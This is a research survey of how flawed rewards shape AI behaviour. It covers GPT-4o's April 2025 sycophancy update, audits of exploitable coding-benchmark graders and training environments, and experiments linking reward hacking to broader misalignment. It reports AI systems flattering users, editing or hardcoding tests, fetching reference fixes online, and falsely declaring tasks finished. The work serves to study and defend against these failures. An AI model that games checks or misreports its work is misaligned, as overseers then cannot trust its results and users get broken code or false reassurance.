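A year before the goblin post, OpenAI had a more serious problem with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which it released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday, April 27, to limit the damage and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

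OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, adds that the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses, along with changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The post does not describe what that signal measured.

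A new reward can do this even if the old one is unchanged, because training optimizes the weighted total. In the invented example below, the primary reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.5, while user feedback gives the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Share of the total reward that comes from user feedback | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
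| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

With one change that shifts 20% of the weight, the candid answer still scores well above the flattering one. A second change of the same size would look just as harmless if tested alone. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher and RL begins to reinforce it. This would fit OpenAI's remark that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

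The evaluations OpenAI ran before releasing the update generally looked good. None of those it used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the published statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Such tests count thumbs-up ratings, preferences between responses and patterns of use. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, so the A/B test was poorly suited to detecting a fault in that reward.

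Some OpenAI staff noticed problems with the new version of ChatGPT before its release, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user, and staff set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released HH anyway because of its metrics, a decision the company later called wrong. It has since said that problems of behaviour and personality can block a launch.

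The investigation supports OpenAI's explanation of the cause. Teams that examined HH afterward concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This confirmation is only partly independent, because the information came from people at the company, though some of them spoke without its approval.

OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. But Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The reward added in April therefore probably strengthened sycophancy that was already there, and going back one version did not remove it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which became the default in August, was less validating.

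The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The April update was live for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these cases, and a list of cases does not establish how much of the harm the chatbot's agreeableness caused. The cases do show that a chatbot's manner can be a serious safety issue. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a polemical post on the company's record, counts GPT-4o as the first of three "warning shots" and also argues that the harm continued after the rollback.

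### Whether weightier traits would spread

The goblin episode is evidence that a reward can affect behaviour outside the condition where a developer applies it. GPT-4o's sycophancy is not evidence of this, because the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, which is also where users' ratings came from. It does show that a modest change in the mix of rewards can alter something more important than vocabulary. A tendency to agree with people affects what a model tells them about a business plan, a quarrel or an illness, so it is much closer to a disposition than a favourite word is.

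Together, these cases suggest that agents could pick up other habits in the same way, since the goblin mechanism doesn't depend on what the habit is. If a grader slightly favoured reports that overstate how much work was done, RL could reinforce overstatement, the shared weights could carry it to other tasks, and fine-tuning data could pass it to the next model. It would also be much harder to find. OpenAI took months to trace the goblins even though it could count them with a text search, which wouldn't detect a small rise in overconfidence.

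Some experimental evidence supports this. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the goblin case and asked when a habit stays limited to the system prompt under which a model learned it. They fine-tuned two small open models on four behaviours (mentioning goblins, sycophancy, reward hacking and short reasoning) under 15 different prompts, producing 120 trained models. For each one, they measured how much more often the behaviour appeared under the training prompt than under the others, with a large gap meaning that the habit stayed mostly limited to the training prompt.

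Under a prompt called Playful Mentor, the gap was 61.9 percentage points for goblins, 26.0 for sycophancy and 18.5 for reward hacking. Goblins were the most confined of the three behaviours, so they may not be unusually prone to spreading. The comparison is rough, because a small gap can also mean that a model learned the behaviour less strongly or already had it.

Habits spread more when the training prompt kept the model close to its default state, as measured from its internal activations. When Zhao and colleagues trained one of the models to reward hack under "You are a helpful assistant", it hacked in 69.0% of cases under that prompt and 69.5% under the others. This is worrying for agent training if developers use similarly plain prompts there. Earlier training mattered too. After a round of goblin training with no system prompt, the gap from a second round under other prompts fell from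 63.5 points to 4.8. OpenAI's loop could have worked similarly if goblin-filled examples had changed the model's ordinary manner before further rewards came.

The health-only experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues is further evidence of this, though its outcome was better. Health conversations took up only 5% of the training compute, so an important trait can spread from a small share of training, at least when the developer rewards it directly.

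There are good reasons not to generalize too far from the goblin case. A model can mention a goblin in almost any answer without making it less correct, whereas a habit such as taking unneeded access can appear only in some tasks and may make the work worse. OpenAI also had no reward or test that discouraged goblins. More serious faults usually meet some opposition, as sycophancy did until other rewards diluted that opposition. Finally, a verbal habit is not a value, since a model that calls an oven a goblin is not pursuing anything, and its manner in chat is weak evidence of what it would do with a company's files.

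A penalty during RL may also keep learned behavior from spreading to other prompts. Zhao and colleagues added one that grows as the model's answers without a system prompt depart from those it gave before training. They tested it on coding problems with a grader that the model could exploit. After ordinary RL, the model hacked the grader in 49.8% of cases under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade hacking. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under any prompt they tried, and the model kept most of its gain in accuracy. They tested only one small model and one known exploit, so it is not yet clear whether the method works in a large run with thousands of environments.

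The point about opposition is the most persuasive of these replies, but opposition protects only against faults that someone grades or measures. In April 2025, OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy and staff who had noticed the problem, but it still released the update because none of the measurements it relied on covered sycophancy.

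## Coding environments that reward wrong answers

A coding grader's mistakes are harder to see than the mentions of goblins in OpenAI's models' outputs, which the company could count with a text search. A correct program and a wrong one can earn the same score, but researchers can find the grader's mistakes by running both programs on more inputs. A false pass occurs when the grader rewards a program that doesn't do what the task asked, and a false failure occurs when it gives no reward to a program that does. In 2026, several groups measured these errors in benchmarks, in public training data and during a training run.

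### How often wrong patches pass

Many public coding tasks come from the history of open-source projects. Each pairs a bug report with the repository as it stood at the time, and the grader runs the tests that came with the project's own fix. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 such tasks, and training collections such as SWE-Gym both work this way. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that collections admit a task after checking only that the original code fails the tests and that the project's fix passes them. Neither check shows whether a wrong patch would also pass.

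Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, searched 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks for such patches:

1. An attacker, at first the model Claude Sonnet 4, receives the bug report, the tests that a repair must pass and the first 30 lines of the reference fix. It writes up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem.
2. Rajan runs the patches that the attacker is confident about against the task's full tests.
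3. A program compares each passing patch with the reference fix and discards copies.
4. Another model writes a script that calls the repaired code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan runs it on the reference fix and on each remaining patch. A task counts as exploitable if any passing patch gives a different result.

The attacker's patches passed on 14 tasks. On three of these, the only patches that passed were the reference fix or a trivial rewording of it, which left 11 exploitable tasks, or 22.4%. The first version of the paper, in June, counted all 14 and reported 28.6%. One passing patch returned the literal word "memoryview" in place of whatever binary data it received. Another patch set a database's security options only for the file names that appear in the test.

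Rajan then gave the same tasks to a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The last column below uses a stricter standard because a patch that differs from the reference on some obscure input can still be a valid fix.

| Attacker | Tasks where a passing patch differed from the reference fix | Tasks where it differed on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
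| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, so the rate depends on the attacker and its hints as well as on the tests. Sonnet 5.5 exploited 28 or 29 tasks in each of three runs, but 35 different tasks across the three, so a single run missed some weaknesses. Rajan therefore recommends that auditors name the attacker and repeat their runs. An environment can also become more exploitable after a laboratory buys it, even if the environment doesn't change, because the model in training gets better.

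The attacker is also an imperfect stand-in for a model in training. Rajan told it to cheat and showed it the tests, whereas an agent training on SWE-Gym tasks normally sees only the bug report and the repository. But a model in training gets many more tries, and RL reinforces whatever earns reward. The rates measure the opportunity to cheat and don't predict how often a model will cheat.

One of Rajan's later checks shows how large that gap can be. On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, Sonnet 5.5 exploited 9 of 112 tasks (8%). Rajan also checked 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on the benchmark's leaderboard and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. That figure depends heavily on the standard of proof. To confirm that a patch was wrong, Rajan required a difference on a stated requirement and three verdicts from models, and treats 0.9% as a lower bound. TestJack, another audit that Rajan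 cites, examined different passing attempts on DeepSWE under a different rule and rejected 43.5% of them.

Careful manual repair doesn't remove the problem either. Engineers spent 404 hours on a second version of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks. Sonnet 5.5 still exploited 23 of the 100 tasks that Rajan sampled from the repaired version, including one whose tests accepted a query rewriter that was just a table of the 16 queries they used. The same attack succeeded on only 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1, a benchmark of command-line work, which shows that much lower rates are possible.

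### Wrong patches in training data

Rajan also looked at patches that a model had learned from. SWE-smith, a collection of tasks with planted bugs, has a public set of 5,016 attempts that were used to fine-tune a model called SWE-agent-LM-32B. Each attempt was kept because its patch passed the tests. The training was supervised fine-tuning, not RL, but the tests determined what the model would imitate, much as a reward would.

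Rajan took one attempt per task from 12 repositories, leaving out patches identical to the reference fix, and got a clear result for 873 of them. Of these, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 19.4%, or 169 attempts, did so on a case that the bug report described. Many of the 169 differences were harmless, such as a different order or format. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 60 of the patches to be wrong, which is 6.9% of the 873. A second model, which didn't see the first one's verdicts, agreed on 56 of those and called another 32 wrong. The rate is therefore 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if one model's verdict is enough.

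Some of these wrong patches would be dangerous in real software. The tests accepted a sign-in service that had dropped its checks for a secure connection and a valid signature. They also accepted a patch that detected the tests' random seeds and looked up the answers in a table.

The same method gave a rate of 5.4% for 485 attempts from R2E-Gym and 2.3% for 384 attempts from a collection that Nvidia released in October. In the Nvidia data, seven of the nine wrong patches were incomplete repairs or repairs that broke something else. In the other two, the tests checked only unrelated work from the same update and so passed patches that did not fix the reported bug. None of the nine looks like an attempt to game the tests. This matters for a model's dispositions because rewarding an honest but incomplete repair may make a model careless, while rewarding it for recognising the test's random seeds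 reinforces cheating. A rate that combines the two overstates how much cheating the data contains.

Zhang and colleagues found a much higher rate of false passes in SWE-Gym, a set of tasks for RL. They collected 1,854 different patches by a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, that passed the tests. Two other models judged 26.1% of them wrong and supported the verdict with a script that exposed a new fault, such as a function that now ignored one of its options. These patches came from a weaker model and from different tasks, which could explain much of the gap. When two of the researchers checked 15 of these verdicts by hand, one agreed with 10 and the other with 12, so the true share may be somewhat lower. The method also misses repairs that are merely incomplete, and counting those would raise the share.

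Rajan's results need independent confirmation. The paper has one author, models from a single family wrote the attacks and the scripts, and no person labelled any of the training attempts. The 12 SWE-smith repositories were not a random sample. Rajan also makes no claim about how learning from the wrong patches affected the model.

### Flaws that surfaced during a training run

Flaws in an environment can also come to light during training, as Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe in *Avalon-M1*. At the company General Reasoning, they trained teams of cooperating agents in 147 environments, many of which had tasks much larger than fixing a bug. They had audited the environments beforehand, but found many of the flaws only through the agents' attempts, and they call the policy, meaning the model in training, "the most thorough auditor".

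Every one to three days, the researchers examined between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. They searched the logs for suspicious commands and for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score. They also rebuilt the three best submissions in each environment to see what these programs really did. By the end they had made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. Some fixes dealt with crashes and time limits, but many concerned the reward:

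| Flaw | Environment repositories fixed |
|---|---|
| Feedback that revealed the reference answer, the rubric or the names of hidden tests | 60 |
| Wrong grades, or tasks that no one could pass | 34 |
| Substantial credit for giving the same answer every time | 16 |
| Credit for "from scratch" work that relied on an existing program or library | 15 |
| A solution left within reach, in files, project history or online | 14 |
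| Rewards for activity itself, or for passive play | 11 |
| Credit for stored answers to public test cases | 2 |

A repository can appear in several rows. The table counts flaws that the researchers fixed, so it doesn't show how often agents used each one. In the most common case, an environment returned too much information after a failed attempt. SWE-rebench V2, a public collection, named every hidden test and reported whether the submission had passed it.

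The rarest flaw in the table appeared in an environment that asked agents to write a C compiler. The agents could see the test programs, and the sandbox contained gcc, an existing compiler that the environment needed for the last steps of each build. The designers knew an agent might store the correct outputs in advance, so the grader also ran each submission on copies of the programs with different names and spacing. One agent used gcc to produce the correct output for every visible test program, then built a lookup table that ignored names and spacing. The lookup table recognised all 518 altered programs, and the submission scored 1,247 points, compared with 289 for the best honest compiler.

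A score like that can cause training to discourage genuine solutions. Suppose GRPO compared eight submissions, with the lookup table scoring 1,247 and seven genuine compilers averaging 200, the best of them at 289. The group's mean would be about 331. Even the best genuine compiler would have a negative advantage, so training would make it less likely.

The researchers then changed the structure of the altered programs, for example by adding redundant parentheses, and the table failed on 98.6% of them. They regard using new test programs for every build as the only complete fix.

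In the compiler case and others, closing one route led agents to another. Several collections had left later versions of the repository in the project history, where an agent could find the official repair. After Zarov and colleagues removed that history from OpenSWE, a public collection, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the repository or the repair from GitHub instead. Those sessions had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. In SWE-rebench V2, 11 of the 19 perfect scores involved material from the network. Because many tasks require downloading software, the researchers couldn't disconnect every sandbox, so they wrote rules about which sites and files each environment could reach.

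In other environments, agents could score well without looking for an answer. In one, the task was to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format. A program that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. In a graphics task, rejection was the expected result for most of the visible test cases, so a driver that rejected every program accounted for about 80% of each of the top three scores.

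Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, report how often they saw such behaviour, and not only how many environments allowed it. Working at Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, they built a system for training coding agents with RL and measured several problems before adding defences:

| Problem | Incidence before defences |
|---|---|
| Agent reads the project history | 4.6–20.5% |
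| Agent edits the test files | 2.4–19.4% |
| Agent downloads the reference fix | 1.9% |
| Grader applies the reference fix itself | 2.5% |

The first two rows are upper limits on cheating, since programmers also have legitimate reasons to read a project's history and edit its tests. The 1.9% rate for downloads is far below the rate in the OpenSWE audit, which was 24 of 66 sessions (36%). The models and tasks differed, but displacement could also explain part of the gap, because Du and colleagues measured the 1.9% while agents could still read the project history and so had less reason to go online.

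The last row describes a fault in the environment, not in the agent. If the grader installs the correct repair before it runs the tests, every attempt passes. Identical scores produce no update, so the agent learns nothing from the task. A leak does more damage when the agent exploits it in only some attempts.

### Tests that reject correct work

Making tests stricter to prevent false passes can create false failures. When Rajan had a model write tests to block known exploits, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result also failed the reference fix. Asking another model to check the repairs did not solve the problem. In one run, that model reported that 7 of 8 exploitable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Zarov and colleagues also found that some of their defences blocked honest programs.

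False failures were already common in the benchmarks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. Rajan reports that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI had picked out hard tasks, but these 82 tasks alone make up about 16% of the full 500. People had already screened this benchmark to remove such tests. In July, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in the original SWE-bench Pro were broken, a wider category than false failures.

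Training sets get less screening, and Zhang and colleagues found that 1,091 of 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks had tests that rejected reasonable repairs for missing an unstated requirement. Two models read each test and flagged any requirement that neither the bug report nor the repository mentioned. A coding agent then wrote a reasonable repair that didn't meet the requirement, and the task counted as flawed if the tests rejected it. In one task, the tests called a private function that the bug report never named, so a programmer could have fixed the bug correctly and still failed. Models judged whether the repairs were reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 45 flagged requirements and agreed that 33 were impossible to infer.

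The flaws were concentrated in tasks that look hard. In a sample matched to their training experiments, 74% of the tasks that the small Qwen model never solved had a test that rejected correct repairs, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. After the researchers added a sentence to one task stating the missing requirement, the model went from passing none of eight attempts to passing seven.

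A zero pass rate is therefore poor evidence that a task is beyond a model's ability. But a laboratory gains little by dropping such tasks, as the usual pass-rate rule requires, because they hardly affect training. The flawed tasks that affect training are the ones the model sometimes passes. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, these flawed tasks supplied about a fifth of the groups that produced an update, whether or not the researchers had first filtered out the tasks that the model never solved.

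### What each error would teach

A false pass reinforces a wrong approach, such as the hack in the invoice example. What the model learns depends on why the patch was wrong. If the model missed a case, it is rewarded for stopping once the visible problem is gone, but if it recognised the test, it is rewarded for studying the grader.

False failures, in which tests reject correct code, teach a model to guess what the test's author had in mind. Suppose a model attempts a task 16 times and produces eight correct repairs. The hidden tests expect a function name that the bug report doesn't mention, and only two of the eight happen to use it. GRPO gives those two an advantage of +2.65. The other six correct repairs get −0.38, the same as the eight wrong attempts. The update therefore favors repairs that use the expected name over repairs that fix the bug equally well.

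About half of the flawed SWE-Gym tasks had tests that required behaviour not requested in the bug report. An agent could pass these tests only by making the right extra change. Training on many such tasks could teach a model to go beyond its instructions. Nobody has tested whether it does, and a model might instead learn the conventions of particular projects, which would be harmless.

The two errors can also reinforce each other. If a test rejects most correct repairs but accepts a special case written for the test, exploiting the test becomes the most reliable way to earn the reward. A laboratory that fixed only the false passes would remove that incentive, but the model would still get no reward for most of its correct repairs.

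Some false failures come from the infrastructure that runs a task. An environment may return a score of zero when a session crashes, and the training algorithm then treats the agent's work as bad. Zarov and colleagues warn that these zeros aren't random, because some ways of working cause more crashes than others. For example, if running a large test suite sometimes exceeded the memory limit, training would discourage an agent from testing its work thoroughly.

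### Whether these errors make models worse at coding

Zhang and colleagues ran the cleanest test of false failures. They trained the Qwen model with GRPO on two sets of 512 tasks each, one from the original SWE-Gym and one from their audited version. The sets matched in difficulty and shared 314 tasks. Over three runs each, training on the audited set gave scores 2.4 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. Filtering the original set by pass rate gave no such gain. The effect is modest, but the original set was already a strong baseline because the researchers had removed many defective tasks from it and limited the share of tasks that the model never solved.

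They found no comparable effect for false passes. They made a third set by adding 493 tests to the audited tasks, which caught about a quarter of the known false passes. Training on this set didn't detectably change scores on the two benchmarks. During training, the model earned 13 points less reward on the tasks with added tests. But when the researchers applied the same tests to patches from the model trained without them, its reward fell by about as much. The added tests caught wrong patches, but training with them didn't noticeably reduce how many the model wrote. Since about three quarters of the false passes remained, a more thorough repair might have had more effect.

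*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered experiment by Chuyifei Zhang, also found little difference. Preregistering means fixing the comparison before seeing the results, so the researcher can't pick whichever analysis looks best. According to Rajan, the experiment used GRPO on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and found a difference of 0.20 points on problems kept out of training. Short problems probably give a model fewer ways to exploit a grader than a whole repository does, so the result may not carry over to agents.

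Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect of environment quality in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, a study of agents that work by typing commands. They used a model to review TMax, a collection of about 15,000 synthetic environments, and it found at least one flaw in more than 60% of them. They removed the flawed environments and any tasks that GPT-5.4 failed twice, which left about 3,500. They then trained models of four sizes on this smaller set and compared them with published results for the full collection. The average gain from RL was 106% larger, or about double, on one benchmark and 30% larger on another.

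That comparison can't show how much harm false passes did. The filter removed tasks with any kind of flaw, as well as tasks that were too hard, and the researchers took the scores for the full collection from its makers' report instead of retraining those models. Difficulty alone can matter a lot. Du and colleagues trained the same model on each of four sets of 951 tasks. Two of the three sets they had screened for difficulty clearly improved the model, but a random set they hadn't screened did not.

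Another experiment by Yao and colleagues offers more direct evidence of harm. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on an unfiltered collection called TermiGen and gave partial credit for passing some of the tests. The model's scores rose on the training tasks and similar ones but fell on other benchmarks. Its attempts also grew shorter, and after reading them, the researchers concluded that the agent had learned to satisfy some of the tests and then declare the task finished. This resembles the early stopping and false claims of completion that Redwood Research described in commercial models. The experiment changed partial credit and test quality together, so it doesn't separate their effects.

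The starting model also mattered. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on a larger and more varied set of examples, the same RL improved its scores on the other benchmarks. They suggest that a model that can do the task honestly has less need of a shortcut. If so, the same flawed grader could have quite different effects on two models, which suggests that what RL teaches depends on the starting model as well as the environment.

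The controlled comparisons suggest that false failures reduce coding ability by a few points and that ordinary false passes reduce it by less. But the benchmarks have weak tests too. Zhang and colleagues scored their models on SWE-bench Verified and the second version of SWE-bench Pro, and Rajan found exploitable tasks in both. If training on weak tests made a model more likely to submit patches that pass the tests without solving the task, these benchmarks would count some of those patches as successes and understate the damage.

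A laboratory that judges the environments it buys by benchmark gains has reason to remove false failures, because doing so raises scores. Removing false passes may raise them very little, so the laboratory has less reason to fix those errors, even if they are the ones that teach a model to cheat.

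## Whether exploiting graders changes behaviour elsewhere

A coding model that learns in training to cheat on its tests produces bad code. The training would do much more harm if it also made the model lie to users or resist oversight in work unrelated to code. This would be emergent misalignment, in which broad misbehaviour appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour.

In the best-known example, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with vulnerable code, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery or a Ponzi scheme when asked how to make money quickly. RL had a similar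 effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the grader rewarded incorrect answers.

A hackable coding environment is a milder case, because its designers want working code and a model that games the tests isn't giving anyone dangerous advice. Even so, *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts Anthropic's finding that models which learned to hack the company's own coding environments became more broadly misaligned. Outside researchers cannot inspect those environments, so tests on other models matter a great deal.

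### A lax grader and a strict one

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report one of the few published experiments that come close to changing only the grader. They compare two copies of a model from the o3-mini family, which OpenAI had trained by RL on the same kinds of programming task. One copy's grader did not detect when the model changed the unit tests, and by the end of training that copy hacked about 80% of the time. The other copy had a stricter grader and almost never tried to hack at the same point in training.

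The main misalignment test had 44 prompts, such as one asking what the model would do as ruler of the world. A strict grader checked the answers for intent to harm or control people, or encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. Both copies scored 0% for misalignment.

The researchers then looked for subtler faults. They asked questions that required a tool the model didn't have, to see whether it would answer confidently anyway. They also set tasks in which the model could make a system more efficient by removing a safety check, and asked about events after its training data ended. The copy that had learned to hack did worse on the missing-tool questions and the safety-check tasks, but not on the questions about later events.

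During training, confident answers without the necessary tool became more common under the lax grader and less common under the strict one. Whether RL on programming tasks made the model more or less honest therefore depended on the grader.

Both faults resemble the original hack, because a model that rewrites a test claims a success it hasn't earned and removes a check that could lower its score. The new behaviour may therefore come from a fairly specific lesson about how to appear successful rather than from malice.

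### Why GPT-4o scored zero

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic answers that changed, skipped or hardcoded the tests. This model did worse than its comparison model on all three subtler evaluations, but it too scored 0% on the main one.

Training GPT-4o on hacks had nevertheless changed its internal activity. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into many separate features. One of these, the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it in ordinary GPT-4o made the model answer like a cartoon villain, and suppressing it in misaligned models reduced their misbehaviour. The feature was more active in the GPT-4o trained on hacks than in its comparison model, though less active than in models trained on bad advice.

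There are at least two reasons why this feature could rise while the score stayed at zero. The main measure counts only malicious, illegal or unethical answers, so a model that pretends to have used a tool can still score 0%. The feature may also rise before behaviour changes. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, the feature's activity rose substantially with only 5% bad examples, but misaligned answers appeared only once bad examples made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code.

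OpenAI's researchers see this as a possible early warning, but the result doesn't show that more training on hacks would have produced malice. GPT-4o became more likely to bluff about missing tools when they amplified a feature linked to lying, but not when they amplified the toxic persona feature.

Another version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before this fine-tuning. Training on hacks raised the rate only in the few areas where the model already misbehaved, while training on bad advice made it misaligned in every area.

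### Whether one hack leads to others

Learning to exploit one grader might also have the narrower effect of making a model cheat more often on other graders. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, tested this with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. *Investigating reward hacking* reports that the group first tried RL on two Qwen 3 models, which learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution that were faulty but passed weak tests.

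The group then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of the exploit types and tested them on the other 13:

| Model after fine-tuning | Unfamiliar exploits found when told to look | Exploited without being told |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | about 35% | under 5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | about 35% | about 25% |

The same examples made both models about equally able to find new exploits, but only GPT-OSS often used these exploits without being asked. The two models that Redwood Research trained to hack, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, diverged in a similar way. Something about the GPT-OSS family may make hacking spread more easily, though neither comparison identifies what.

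EleutherAI measured only hacking, but *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reported that training on examples of hacking harmless tasks can lead to broader misalignment. OpenAI's GPT-4o also learned from examples of hacking and scored 0% on the main measure, so the result could depend on the examples, the model or the strictness of the test.

### A replication with more serious misconduct

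Jose and Stastny built an open environment to repeat Anthropic's experiment. They took 103 coding problems and made the test cases wrong, so that a correct program would fail. The model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. They gave it hints about these exploits in the system prompt and trained it with GRPO. In the runs where the model learned to hack, it hacked almost every time by the end of training.

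They then tested the trained models for misconduct in three ways:

- An auditing model held conversations with them based on 101 scenarios and scored the results on eight measures, such as deceiving the user and cooperating with misuse.
- In an office simulation, the model learned that its employer was about to install a system for detecting misaligned AI, along with information that it could use for blackmail to stop this.
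- As a trading assistant, the model learned that the firm would expand its role if one more human manager were caught breaking the rules. It had the opportunity to invent a violation.

The overall score averages ten numbers, eight from the conversations and one from each of the other two tests. The score rose as the model learned to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. It also stayed low when the model trained on a version of the environment with the exploits patched. Each condition had five runs, so a single unlucky run does not explain the difference.

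This is the best public evidence that RL on hackable tasks can affect unrelated behaviour. But it covers only one model and one environment, and Claude models both conducted the conversations and judged the results. The hints could also matter, because a model may treat an exploit described in its instructions differently from one it discovers itself. Attempts with other open models have produced inconsistent results, and some found no wider misalignment.

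### Permitting the hack

Inoculation prompting, described earlier, might keep reward hacking from causing misalignment elsewhere without any change to the reward. The developer permits the hack during training and removes the permission before release. Jose and Stastny told Llama that its only goal was to pass the tests and that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learned to hack, but its misalignment score was very close to that of models that had never learned to.

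It may seem odd that one sentence could do this, since the hack earns the same reward either way. The reason lies in what the algorithm makes more likely. Leaving out the terms that limit its size, the GRPO update for one rollout is

update ∝ A × ∇ log π(rollout | instruction and task)

Here A is the advantage, π is the probability the model assigns to the rollout, and ∇ gives the change in weights that would raise that probability fastest. A depends only on the rewards in the group, but π depends on everything the model has read, including the instruction. The update therefore makes the model more likely to hack against instructions if the instruction forbids hacking, and more likely to hack with permission if the instruction allows it.

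Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, compared five such instructions, which they adapted from Anthropic's experiment. All five followed the same description of three ways to fool the tests:

| Name | What the researchers told the model | What a reward for hacking might teach |
|---|---|---|
| Please hack | Hack whenever possible, because this helps developers find flaws | Do what the developer asks |
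| Hacking okay | The only goal is to pass the grading script | Follow an unusual but clear goal |
| Neutral | Models have been seen to do these things | Use whatever works |
| Don't hack | These behaviours are undesirable, so solve the problem normally | Ignore an instruction when it costs reward |
| Only misaligned AIs hack | Only "dangerously misaligned AIs" would do this | Act like the AI in the warning |

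The last column is an interpretation, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether models learn these lessons. But it explains why some researchers expect forbidding exploits to be worse than not mentioning them. In the last row, the model reads that a behaviour is the mark of a dangerous AI and is then rewarded for that behaviour. If the model already associates dangerous AIs with deception and sabotage, the update might strengthen those tendencies too.

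Permission could also help because a model that already follows an instruction to hack needs less training to earn the reward, which leaves less opportunity for side effects. Suppose a task has no honest solution, and the model makes 16 attempts. If the model is told not to hack and hacks once, that rollout gets an advantage of +3.87. If it is told to hack and does so all 16 times, the rewards are identical, so the weights don't change. In practice, a model usually has to learn the hack under either instruction, so this can be only part of the explanation.

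*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the general idea as cutting the link between a flawed reward and the model's behaviour in deployment. It proposes a related method in which the model is given labels showing how strict the evaluation is, which keeps a link between the weak feedback and the behaviour the developer wants.

### What the five instructions changed

Hu and colleagues at Meta trained four open models with each instruction on 1,461 difficult programming problems. The training grader accepted all three hacks. The researchers also ran each submission through a stricter grader that blocked the hacks, but they did not use its results in the reward.

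Every model learned to hack under every instruction, although telling the models not to hack delayed the behaviour and modestly reduced it. Pass rates rose on the lax grader but stayed near zero on the strict one, so almost all the apparent progress was fake.

The wording had a much larger effect on what the models wrote in their reasoning before submitting code. Claude Opus 4.8 read this reasoning for confirmed hacks and judged whether it openly described the trick:

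| Instruction | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please hack | 98.0% | 98.7% | 91.0% | 99.3% |
| Hacking okay | 99.0% | 98.6% | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| Neutral | 2.0% | 97.7% | 20.3% | 100.0% |
| Don't hack | 0.7% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 88.6% |
| Only misaligned AIs hack | 1.0% | 1.7% | 59.3% | 89.9% |

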